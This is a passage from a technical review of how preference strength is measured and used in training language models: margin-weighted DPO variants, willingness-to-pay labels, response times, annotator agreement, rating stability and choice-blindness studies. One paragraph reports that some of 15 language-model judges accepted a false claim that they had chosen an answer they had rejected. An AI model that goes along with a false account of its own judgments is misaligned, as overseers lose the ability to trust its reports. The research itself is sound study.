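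In DPO-PoP, the way developers select comparisons also affects how often the model trains on each preference pair. In one version, each pair appears equally often as the stronger one. In the other, the researchers match pairs at random and use twice as many comparisons as there are pairs, so each pair appears in four comparisons on average. The model trains on a pair only when it is the stronger of the two. It therefore trains about twice on a pair of middling strength, nearly four times on one of the strongest, and almost never on one of the weakest. Random matching thus gives stronger preferences more weight, in addition to the margin, and Chittepu and colleagues liken it to the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. If this version produces a better model, the weighting may explain the improvement as much as the margins do.

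### Amplifying weak preferences

Some researchers want training to do the reverse and concentrate on weak preferences. Rho (2025) argues in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that pairs with a large gap are easy, so further training on them leads to overfitting, while pairs with a small gap contain the subtle distinctions a model still has to learn. An earlier method, identity preference optimization (IPO), has a crude version of this effect. It uses squared error but gives every pair the same target, so weak preferences get a higher target, and strong ones a lower target, than they would if targets matched preference strength.

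Rho's method, MADPO, adjusts each pair separately. It first trains an ordinary reward model on the binary choices, then uses that model's estimated gap, *h*, to weight the DPO loss:

weight = σ(*c* × *h*) / σ(*h*)

The coefficient *c* is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. The estimated gap is negative when the reward model scores the rejected response above the preferred one, so reversing the label on a pair changes its weight.

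Suppose the reward model scores the tidy list one point above the paragraph, and *c* is 3. Under Bradley-Terry, 73% of labels should favour the list. The formula weights those labels at 1.30 and labels for the paragraph at 0.18. About 95% of the total weight then favours the list, and the best gap rises from 1 to 3. MADPO therefore amplifies a weak preference largely by reducing the weight of labels from people who disagree with it.

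When the estimated gap is large, the formula would give enormous weights to labels that contradict the reward model. Rho therefore sets the weight to 1 when the estimated gap falls below a negative threshold. To test this cap, he reversed the labels on 30% of the training pairs, all with large estimated gaps. Gradients spiked by orders of magnitude without the cap but stayed close to those of plain DPO with it.

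The cap also removes most of the damping that strong preferences were supposed to get. Rho proves that the best gap is *c* × *h* and states this for every pair, but with the cap it holds only below the threshold. With an estimated gap *h* of 8, a *c* of 0.5 and the threshold of 7 that Rho used in his test, the formula gives a best gap of 4, while the capped weights give 7.98. Strong pairs still get a slightly smaller push during training, but the weight can never fall below one half if the label agrees with the reward model.

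Wang and colleagues would have the model learn most from the pancake recipe with the wrong milk, while Rho's method, MADPO, would have it learn more from the tidy list. They disagree partly about what a small gap between reward scores means. If the reward model scores two answers similarly because it hasn't yet learned to distinguish them, extra training on that pair is useful. If the scores are similar because people hardly care which answer they get, MADPO trains the model to exaggerate a trivial preference. The reward gap alone can't distinguish these cases, but an annotator's rating might.

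### Margins based on the model's own errors

Two methods from 2025 calculate margins from the model being trained and use no measure of human preference strength. Both can build on SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, and gives every pair the same margin.

*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) argues that such methods train too much on pairs the model already ranks correctly and too little on those it gets wrong. It also observes that plain DPO contains a hidden margin. If the gap between two answers is calculated from the trained model's probabilities alone, the reference model's preference between them acts as the margin, and that preference need not match any annotator's.

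Their method, AMaPO, compares each pair's gap with the average gap in its batch (the group of pairs that the model processes in one training step):

margin = max(average gap × (average gap − *g*) / standard deviation, 0)

A pair at or above a positive average gets no margin. For the others, AMaPO replaces the margin with β × exp(margin), where β is the constant that scales the rewards. A stop-gradient keeps training from altering the margin directly. Suppose the average and the standard deviation are both 1, and β is 3, which worked best in the researchers' tests. A pair with a gap of 1.1 has no margin, one with a gap of 0.9 has a margin of 3.3, and one with a gap of −1 has a margin of about 22. Deng and colleagues describe this as giving a zero margin to correctly ranked pairs, but the pair at 0.9 is correctly ranked and still gets a large margin because it is slightly below average.

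*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach. Its method, gamma-PO, gives larger margins to pairs that the model already separates well and smaller ones to pairs with similar scores. In the paper's example, someone asks for ways to relieve stress at work. Hiking at weekends and stretching during breaks are both sensible answers, so a preference between them may be noise, but a preference for hiking over drinking more alcohol is probably reliable.

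The method chooses margins that minimise

average of −log σ(*g* − margin) + τ × unevenness of the margins

where τ sets how heavily the second term counts. Raising a margin adds less to the first term when the gap is already large, so well-separated pairs get the largest margins. The second term measures how far the margins are from being equal, and it keeps them from collapsing. Sun and colleagues show that lowering the margin for an ambiguous pair works approximately like label smoothing, in which training treats each label as having a small chance of being wrong.

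A pair that the model ranks opposite to its label therefore gets a large margin in AMaPO and a small one in gamma-PO. AMaPO's choice makes sense if the label is right, and gamma-PO's makes sense if the label is unreliable. In both methods, the margin directs training effort and doesn't measure how much anyone preferred the chosen answer, so good results from either would not be evidence that human preference strength is useful.

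### Where the strengths come from

Papers on all these methods talk about margins, but the numbers have very different origins.

| Work | Source of the strength | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Annotators' four-step ratings | Margin |
| Wang and colleagues | Annotators' three-step ratings | Weight |
| Whitfill and Slocum | Amounts annotators say they would pay | Squared-error target |
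| Amini and colleagues | Classifiers for sentiment and toxicity; human ratings of summaries | Margin |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4's ratings; votes on Reddit | Soft target |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Comparisons based on AI judges' scores or made by GPT-4.1 | Lower bound |
| Rho | Reward model trained on binary choices | Weight |
| Deng and colleagues; Sun and colleagues | The model in training | Margin |

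*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) presents margins estimated by a reward model as a cheaper alternative to human annotation. However, a reward model trained on choices gets no new information from people about the strength of their preferences. Using its estimates in training may help the optimisation, but Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem still applies.

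Whitfill and Slocum put ODPO in this category, writing that it takes its strengths from a reward model that learned from ordinal feedback. But Amini and colleagues took the strengths for summaries from quality scores that people had given on a rating scale, and used classifiers only for sentiment and toxicity. The quality scores contain human information about strength, even though people rated each summary separately and never said how much they preferred one to the other.

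Kim and colleagues use sources that measure a person's preference strength less directly. GPT-4's ratings give the gap between two answers as scored by another model. Reddit votes come from people, but they count how many readers liked an answer, so a thousand readers with a slight preference can produce a bigger difference than ten with a strong one.

Where a method gets its strength values determines whether it depends on the measurement claim, that people's reports of strength reflect something stable. The margins in *Llama 2*, the weights of Wang and colleagues, the amounts in cardinal DPO and the ODPO experiment on summaries all depend on strengths that annotators reported. AMaPO doesn't use these reports, so it could work just as well if people had no stable preference strengths.

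## How can preference strength be measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers have measured preference strength with graded scales, separate ratings, prices, comparisons between preferences, response times and agreement among annotators. These measures agree only partly. When people rate an answer "much better", other people tend to choose it too, but response time has been almost unrelated to whether annotators agree. Each measure depends on an assumption about how a preference turns into a number.

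### Graded scales and separate ratings

The simplest measure is a graded scale, such as "slightly better" to "much better". Using it assumes that people can sort their preferences into a few levels, and that "much better" means the same for a poem as for a computer program. The ratings give only an order, so developers who need numbers must choose them. The larger margins in *Llama 2* and the weights of Wang and colleagues both count the strongest rating three times as much as "slightly better", a ratio that didn't come from the annotators. Whitfill and Slocum object that a 1 on a five-point scale doesn't mean a fifth as good as a 5.

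Two sets of numbers can both fit the annotators' ratings perfectly but give different results when preferences conflict. If the three levels are worth 1, 2 and 3, two "better" pairs outweigh one "much better" pair by 4 to 3. If they are worth 1, 3 and 10, one "much better" pair outweighs three "better" pairs by 10 to 9.

People also agree less about strength than about direction. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers judged the same 600 pairs of app screens on a four-point scale with no neutral option. On average, two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time but gave the same rating only 38.6% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.248 for the choices and 0.104 for the ratings. Part of that drop comes from how alpha was calculated. The figures are consistent with a version that treats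 the four ratings as unrelated categories, so it counts "A better" versus "A much better" as just as large a disagreement as "A much better" versus "B much better". The designers also used the scale very differently, with the milder ratings making up between 6% and 99.5% of each designer's answers.

Finer scales can take more effort to use. In a user study on teaching robots, *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) found that people considered graded feedback slightly harder to give than a simpler "soft choice". Graded feedback had better quantitative results overall, but users' ratings of the robots' final behaviour did not differ significantly between the two formats.

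Some developers have annotators score each answer on its own and then subtract one score from the other. This is efficient, since four scores give six differences. It assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and that annotators apply the same standard to both answers. The difference also contains the errors in both scores. If these errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 1 point, as large as the step between neighbouring scores. Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that annotators who agree on which answer is better may still score the answers inconsistently.

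### Willingness to pay

Measuring preference strength in money avoids having to assign numbers to verbal ratings. For their CardinalPrefs dataset, Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of labelling model outputs. They took prompts and answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each pair of answers, the annotators chose the better one and entered the most they would willingly pay to get it instead of the other.

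The five annotators produced more than 25,000 judgments. They reported informally that naming an amount made each item take 6–10% longer than a plain choice, which is little extra time if the amounts accurately reflect preference strength. Whitfill and Slocum put everyone on one scale by dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation.

Several features of the protocol make the amounts harder to interpret. Some annotators valued improvements in money and others valued them relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the dataset includes both kinds of answer. Each training item came from one annotator, so we can't tell from the data whether a second person would have named a similar amount. On a small separate set, the researchers found "congruence" of about 67% between annotators, but they don't define the term. They also paid bonuses for congruence, which gave annotators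 a reason to guess what others would say. Annotators were also valuing answers to other people's questions, so a student who already knows what a linked list is might pay nothing for an explanation that a beginner badly needs.

Whitfill and Slocum assume that value is linear in money, which economists call quasi-linear utility. This is plausible for small sums, when spending another dollar hardly changes what a person can afford. It is less plausible for an answer that prevents a poisoning, because the most someone would pay then depends on how much money they have. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation can correct for a wealthier annotator who doubles every amount, but not for one whose amounts stop rising at a personal limit.

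The best known of economists' other objections to survey prices is hypothetical bias, the tendency to name more than one would really pay. The CardinalPrefs annotators never had to pay the sums they named. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that real payments would be ideal, but cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues to argue that paid and unpaid amounts are "not majorly dissimilar".

For training, the average size of the bias matters less than whether it inflates every amount by the same factor. If an annotator doubles every amount, the ratios between them stay the same, and so do the trade-offs. But suppose she would really pay $4 to correct a medical answer and $1 to tidy an essay, yet says $12 and $1.50 because medical errors sound serious. The ratio rises from 4 to 8, and dividing by her standard deviation won't correct it. An average from many studies of other goods can't rule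 out this distortion.

Another objection is insensitivity to scale, where the amount offered barely rises with the size of the benefit. An annotator might offer $2 to correct one wrong dose in a table and $2.20 to correct ten, because both feel like "fixing a dangerous table". The CardinalPrefs amounts range from 0.13 for the "nuclear family" pair to 6.34 for the spreadsheet error, but those pairs differ in kind, so they don't show whether annotators would offer close to ten times as much for ten times the benefit.

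Whitfill and Slocum checked the amounts against annotators' choices between whole models, in their experiment with models that differed on only three prompts. Across 401 cases, a loss fitted to the amounts favoured the model annotators preferred 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for DPO on the choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.67% and 33.33%. This is the best evidence that the amounts add up across prompts as the theory requires, but it is weakened because the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

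### When choices and prices disagree

The deepest objection to prices is that a person's choices and prices can point in opposite directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed this with pairs of bets. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give one of the pairs:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average result |
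|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 97% | $4 | $1 | $3.85 |
| Riskier | 31% | $16 | $1.50 | $3.93 |

In three experiments with 261 male undergraduates, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked participants to choose between paired bets and later to price each bet separately. Participants who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. The researchers varied whether people named buying or selling prices, and whether they played the bets for real or earned an hourly wage. They later found the same reversal among experienced gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino, so low stakes and inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

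Their explanation is that the two tasks draw attention to different things. People give the odds a lot of weight when they choose, but when they name a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so the $16 pulls the price up. If so, neither answer directly measures a value the person already had in mind.

CardinalPrefs rules out the simplest form of reversal, because annotators chose the better answer before pricing the improvement. Reversals could still occur between pairs. An annotator might say that correcting a wrong dose matters more than correcting a $9,000 error in a tax calculation, yet name a higher price for the tax answer because it involves a large dollar figure. The order a developer trains on would then depend on which question annotators were asked. Separate ratings are more prone to reversal, because annotators judge each answer alone, as the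 students did when they priced each bet.

### Comparing one preference with another

Chittepu and colleagues propose comparisons that need no prices or rating levels. They base the format on MACBETH, a method that Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick published in 1994 to help people make complex decisions. In MACBETH, a person compares options two at a time and describes each difference in attractiveness in words, such as "weak" or "strong". The analyst then looks for scores for the options that make every "strong" difference larger than every "weak" one.

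Suppose someone prefers answer A to B and B to C, and calls the first difference weak and the second strong. Scores of 5, 4 and 0 fit these judgments, because A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 4. If the person then calls the difference between A and C weak, no scores will fit, because that difference must be larger than the one between B and C, which they called strong. The method can detect inconsistent judgments this way, though many sets of scores may fit consistent judgments.

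In Chittepu and colleagues' version, a judgment that the preference for A over B is stronger than the one for C over D implies

reward of A − reward of B > reward of C − reward of D

It assumes that gaps are comparable even when the prompts are unrelated, and it doesn't record how much larger the first gap is. Gaps of 100 and 0.2 produce the same label as gaps of 0.3 and 0.2.

This limits how well the labels can resolve the trade-offs in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. In their medical example, the preference for the correction is the strongest whether the correction is worth 100 or 0.3, so an annotator would give the same labels in both cases. But the right model differs, because the two small improvements are together worth 0.4, which is more than the correction in the second case. Further comparisons could distinguish the cases if the pairs shared answers and formed chains of equal steps,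 as in Suppes and Winet's proof. Randomly pairing unrelated prompts doesn't provide such chains.

Chittepu and colleagues argue that their comparisons carry more information than coarse ratings because they can be used to infer continuous margins during training. The comparisons can show which of two "much better" preferences is stronger, but annotators supply only this order. The continuous values come from the model's current reward gaps.

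Nobody has yet shown that people can reliably judge which of two preferences is stronger in this setting. Chittepu and colleagues did not test human annotators. They matched 5,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback at random and used GPT-4.1 to label which preference in each match was stronger. GPT-4.1 labeled 7.9% of the comparisons as ties. For the rest, its labels matched the order of the UltraFeedback score differences 75.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models also produced the UltraFeedback scores, so the 75.4% figure measures agreement between AI judges.

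Chittepu and colleagues motivate their format with studies in which people answered more reliably when picking the best and worst items from a list than when rating each item. They don't present these studies as evidence of how annotators would behave. Picking an item from a list is also easier than comparing two preferences, which requires an annotator to read two prompts and four answers, judge two differences and decide which is larger.

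### Response time

Annotation software can record response time automatically, so annotators don't have to answer an extra question. Researchers usually justify using response time to measure preference strength with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold. They often assume that the average speed at which evidence builds up, called the drift rate, is proportional to the difference in value between the options. If so, stronger preferences should lead to faster choices.

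In the simplest version, the evidence starts midway between two thresholds. The chance of choosing an option is then the same logistic function of the gap as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the average decision time can also be calculated from the gap. The table shows both.

| Gap | Chance of choosing the better answer | Average decision time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
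| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% |

When the gap grows from 5 to 10, choices hardly change but response time halves. Response times could therefore distinguish between strong preferences that lead to nearly the same choices. Kaufmann and colleagues note that for weak preferences, choices already vary enough to be informative, and response times add less.

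Real response times depend on much more than preference strength. Some annotators read faster or demand more evidence before they decide, and long answers take longer to read. Annotators might also spot an obvious typo in two seconds but need two minutes to notice a dangerous dose, which would make their preference against the typo look stronger.

Kaufmann and colleagues designed their method, ResponseRank, to cope with some of these problems. It compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's judgments of texts of similar length. In each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking with its reward gaps. For two comparisons, with a gap of *g*₁ for the faster and *g*₂ for the slower, the model gives the ranking a probability of

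exp(*g*₁) / (exp(*g*₁) + exp(*g*₂) + 1) × exp(*g*₂) / (exp(*g*₂) + 1)

This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The 1s come from an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. It always ranks last, which pushes both real gaps above zero. With one comparison in a group, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. The method uses only the order of the response times, so one very slow response has little effect, and developers can replace time with any other signal of preference strength.

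Kaufmann and colleagues measure the correlation between the sizes of true and predicted gaps, which they call the Pearson distance correlation. It ignores direction, so a model that ranked every pair backwards but got every size right would score a perfect 1. The measure therefore has to be used alongside accuracy.

When the researchers stopped grouping response times by simulated annotator, ResponseRank's score in the simulation with error-free choices fell from 0.67 to 0.42, below the 0.53 for choices alone, because some annotators were much faster than others. With shuffled times, it fell to 0.27. The method can therefore use response times that contain information about preference strength. The simulated times contained this information by design, so the simulation doesn't show whether real ones do.

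Computing the correlation also requires the true values, which nobody has for real people. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on a large dataset and treating the gaps between its scores as the truth when evaluating models trained on less data. Testing the measurement claim this way would be circular, because it assumes that choices reveal strength correctly.

### Three signals on the same data

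Kaufmann and colleagues compared three signals of preference strength using MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences on 10,461 pairs of real answers. Two people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. They marked each preference as clear or slight, and the dataset includes the time they spent. For each pair, the researchers sampled one person's choice as the training label. They then ranked the pairs by response time, by that person's stated strength or by agreement among all four annotators.

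They trained each reward model 30 times and tested it on RewardBench and its harder successor, RewardBench 2. Both benchmarks test whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones.

| Signal added to the choices | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 78.4 |
| Random ranking | 47.7 | 76.3 |
| Response time | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| Agreement | 55.6 | 80.0 |

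Agreement improved the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points and matched the final choices-only score with about 30% fewer pairs. Stated strength added 0.6 points, a gain that was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Response time did no better than a random ranking.

The researchers suspect that the recorded times are a poor measure of how long the decision took, because they also include the time annotators spent rating strength, assessing several qualities and justifying their answers. For individual annotators, the typical correlation between time and text length was 0.47. Over the whole dataset, the correlation between time and agreement was −0.05, which is in the expected direction but close to zero. The researchers attribute the weak result for stated strength partly to noise in people's reports and partly to the two-level scale. ResponseRank can only rank comparisons against others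 with a different rating. Slight preferences outnumbered clear ones, so 33.1% of the comparisons could not be matched and contributed only the annotator's choice.

The comparison favored agreement in several ways. Agreement drew on four people's judgments, while stated strength used one person's. Its rankings contained 4.58 pairs on average, while most of the rankings by stated strength contained two. Agreement also included stated strength, because the researchers counted a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5 before averaging. Four people who all slightly prefer an answer therefore give a score of 0.5, the same as three who clearly prefer it and one who clearly prefers the other. Changing the weight of a slight preference to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference, which suggests that the number of people on each side mattered most.

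Gains also depend on how training uses a signal. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the same agreement scores as soft targets in the Bradley-Terry loss, the gain on RewardBench 2 shrank from 3.0 points to 0.5 and was no longer significant. Other gains had nothing to do with strength. On held-out MultiPref pairs, training with stated strength raised accuracy from 70.9% to 73.9%, but training with a random ranking raised it to 72.2%, and training on choices alone for two passes through the data instead of three raised it to 74.2%. A better benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a signal measures preference strength.

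### What the disagreement means for the measurement claim

If one stable quantity underlies all these measures, they should rank the same preferences in roughly the same order. Stated strength and agreement match to some extent. Peng and colleagues sorted their app screens into 20 types, such as forms and login pages, and found a correlation of 0.774 across types between how often designers agreed on the winner and how often they used the extreme ratings. A correlation between averages for 20 types can be much higher than one between individual pairs.

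*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a similar relation for individual pairs of answers in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. The researchers hid one annotator's judgment and kept only the pairs where all the remaining annotators agreed on the better answer. The more strongly those annotators preferred it, the more likely the hidden annotator was to have chosen it too. So the ratings contain information, but the same result would appear if annotators wrote "much better" whenever the winner was easy to see, even if they didn't care much about the difference.

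The gain from using agreement on MultiPref is ambiguous in the same way. Agreement can improve a reward model by showing which labels other people would confirm, since the rest are more likely to be mistakes or matters of taste. This would help even if nobody had a stable strength of preference. Agreement also describes a group, while the measurement claim is about a quantity in one person.

The failure of response time doesn't refute the claim either, because the times recorded in MultiPref included much besides making the choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals are a bigger problem for the claim, since the same people gave conflicting answers about the same bets. Still, different measures can't be expected to agree perfectly when even a single measure can give different results on repetition. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated 75 comparisons after three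 days preferred the same answer only 68.0% of the time.

The choice of measure can therefore decide which preferences a model treats as strong. Annotators would probably pay far more to correct dangerous medical advice than an obvious spelling mistake. But they might agree equally often on both corrections, and they might choose the correct spelling faster, which would make that preference look stronger when measured by response time. A developer who trained on response times could end up with a model that prioritizes correct spelling over safe medical advice.

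## Are reports of strength stable, and do they show more than confidence?

Reports of strength are only partly stable, and existing tests can't distinguish a strong preference from a confident one. In one small repeat test, people stuck to their "much better" choices more often than to their "slightly better" ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Even if ratings were perfectly stable, that wouldn't show what annotators meant by them.

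### What an annotator may mean by "much better"

An annotator who marks an answer "much better" may mean that it is worth far more to her, that she is sure of her choice, that she expects others to agree, or that the question is important. Only the first of these is preference strength. Suppose an annotator with no medical training judges the pairs in this table.

| Pair | Difference in value | Her confidence | Agreement she expects | Importance of the prompt |
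|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer says two medicines are safe together, the other says they are dangerous | Large | Low | Low | High |
| Both answers correctly warn about the medicines, but one has a typo | Small | High | High | High |
| Two limericks about a cat, one in a style of humour that few people share with her | Moderate | High | Low | Low |

If she uses "much better" for large differences in value, she gives it only to the conflicting medical answers. If she uses it to show confidence, she gives it to the typo and the limericks instead. If she uses it to show how important the question is, she gives it to both medical pairs.

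How to train on a strength label depends on what the annotator meant by it. If she meant that one response is much better, the reward gap should be larger. If she meant that she is confident, the label is closer to an estimate of the chance that her choice is right. That suits a soft target, so if she is 88% sure, the gap should be 2. If she meant that the prompt is important, every pair for that prompt should get more weight. Papers on margin-aware training rarely separate these meanings. Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, treat agreement among annotators as a relatively clean signal of preference strength, although people can agree about a typo that hardly matters.

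People's confidence in a choice can depend on how much they like both options, as well as on how much they prefer one to the other. In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (Brus, Aebersold and colleagues, 2021), 33 people rated how much they wanted to eat various foods, then chose between pairs of them and said how confident they were. Confidence rose with the difference in value between the two foods, but it rose much more with their combined value (standardised effects of 0.05 and 0.28). A higher combined value did not make people more likely to pick the food they had rated higher. If annotators behave in the same way and report confidence as strength, they will write "much better" more often when both answers are excellent than when both are poor, even if the difference in value is the same.

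Brus and colleagues found that when a person's two ratings of the foods differed more, their choices became less consistent, but their confidence hardly changed. Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, found that certainty about an option's value affects both consistency and confidence. The results may differ because Lee and Coricelli used three measures of certainty, while Brus and colleagues relied on the variation between ratings. In both experiments, the difference in value between the options was only one of several influences on how confident people felt.

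### Do "much better" choices last?

The repeat test comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of whether chatbots give better answers when they can draw on a user's personal history. Participants judged pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

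| Original rating | Same answer preferred after three days | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |

The difference is 15.3 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the figure would vary by chance between samples of this size, is

√(0.739 × 0.261 / 46 + 0.586 × 0.414 / 29) = 0.112

or 11.2 points. The difference is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. The data are compatible with anything from a 7-point advantage for "slightly better" to a 37-point advantage for "much better". Even this range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 75 judgments as independent when they came from only ten people. One careless participant could have produced several of the reversals.

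The test also ignored changes in how strongly people preferred an answer. Someone who moved from "much better" to "slightly better" counted as consistent because they still preferred the same answer. The measurement claim requires the strength to be stable too, and the reported results don't show how many of the 46 "much better" ratings stayed the same three days later.

The five-point scale, which had "about the same" in the middle, may account for some of the difference. A "slightly better" rating has to move only one step to reach the middle, while a "much better" rating has to move two. If every rating drifted at random by similar amounts, "much better" ratings would still favor the same option more often. This pattern would fit the claim that the ratings measure a real quantity with some noise, but it would also appear if they measured only confidence.

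Because the slight preferences had low consistency, the researchers tested their models only on "much better" pairs. Margin-aware training gives those pairs more weight without excluding the rest, and these figures suggest how much that would help. Overall, 24 of the 75 choices (32%) didn't hold. If "slightly better" had a weight of 1 and "much better" a weight of 3, the choices that didn't hold would make up 29% of the total weight. The improvement is small because about a quarter of the strong preferences didn't hold either.

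Research on political and social attitudes has not established that strong views last longer. *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* describes the earlier evidence as mixed. Some studies found extreme attitudes more stable, one found them no more stable, and another found them more stable only on some topics. The paper suggests that the time between measurements may matter, and that people with extreme views may resist change for weeks but not for years. Three days is therefore a short interval for testing stability, since people might use a model for a year or more.

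### Would people notice if someone swapped their choice?

People show "choice blindness" when they fail to notice that someone has replaced the option they chose with the one they rejected. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the wrong photograph. They objected only 13% of the time.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this with the kind of data that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant chose an answer that used Venus to explain why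 Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu concludes that annotators build their preferences during the task and that these preferences are less stable than RLHF assumes. The written explanations give mixed evidence for this. In 42 cases (21%), people justified the swapped answer by its own content, as in the Lucifer example. But in 69 cases (34.5%), they gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they had retained some trace of that choice. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to match to either answer. The page also showed only one answer, which made the swap hard to spot. Many of the pairs may have been close, since participants agreed with the original labels only 56.1% of the time.

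People may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of people who had chosen between photographs, because pupils widen with surprise. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported anything. The effect also depended strongly on how easily people could tell the two options apart. The researchers attribute the silence to hesitation about speaking up, and argue that people know their own choices better than earlier experiments implied.

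Wu replies that silent noticing makes no difference to training, because annotation platforms record labels, not pupil size. Wu would be right if platforms swapped annotators' labels, but in ordinary annotation they keep the original click, so the 91% rate of undetected swaps is not an error rate for training data. The experiment is useful as evidence about whether annotators have preferences at all, and for that purpose it matters a great deal whether they noticed the swaps.

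Wu's participants didn't rate the strength of their preferences, so the study can't show whether people defend strong preferences better than weak ones. Two older experiments bear on this, and neither gives strength much of a role:

- Somerville and McGowan (2016), in *Can chocolate cure blindness?*, tested children aged 8 to 12. When the options were chocolates, only 10–20% of the children missed the swap. Children who liked chocolate more were more likely to notice, but it made no difference how strongly they preferred one chocolate to another.
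- Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, tested 32 adults with photographs of faces. Once people had noticed one swap, they were more likely to notice later ones if they had felt certain of their choice. The difference between their attractiveness ratings of the two faces didn't predict this. The analysis covered only 30 trials, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

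In the first case, the relevant factor was how much the children cared about the subject, and in the second it was confidence. How much someone cares about a subject is closer to the importance of a prompt than to the gap between two answers.

Taya and colleagues also found a sign of stability. Shortly after a swap, people rated the two faces an average of 0.38 standard deviations apart in attractiveness, compared with 0.91 for pairs without a swap. About two weeks later, the differences were almost the same, at 0.55 and 0.58. The swap seems to have disturbed the preference temporarily without replacing it.

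### Do errors in weak preferences do more harm?

Wu also trained reward models with 30% of the labels reversed and compared their preferences on held-out pairs with those of a model trained on the original labels. Reversing the labels for pairs with the smallest reward gaps changed 40% of the preferences, reversing those with the largest gaps changed 23%, and reversing a random 30% changed about 20%.

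Wu argues that this makes choice blindness especially damaging, because people are most easily misled about weak preferences. The evidence for that link comes from 15 language models acting as judges. Wu told them that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected, and some accepted this more often when their original preference was "weak". But Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the human label and as weak if it didn't, which measures agreement rather than strength. The gaps in the training experiment also came from a model, in this case a reward model. Neither result shows that human annotators make more mistakes on pairs they call "slightly better".

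If they do, that would support Wang and colleagues' case for giving those labels less weight, even if the ratings don't measure value.

### Ratings without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators sometimes have no preference to report. They borrow the ideas of non-attitudes and constructed preferences from the behavioural sciences. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random between interviews. A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In a classic example, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people's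 preferences could reverse depending on whether they chose between options or priced them.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. One person saw the same exchange three times, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers call this a non-attitude because they can't think of any preference about a routine greeting that would explain such different scores. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.

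The researchers began with 136 pairs of ratings in which the same person had judged very similar prompts and given scores at least 15 points apart. They kept the 44 pairs with identical prompts, identical answers and the same chatbot. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes such as not reading the answer, and one as a real but unsettled view. Because all 44 were selected for inconsistency, these figures don't show how common each problem is in the data as a whole, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate this for non-attitudes.

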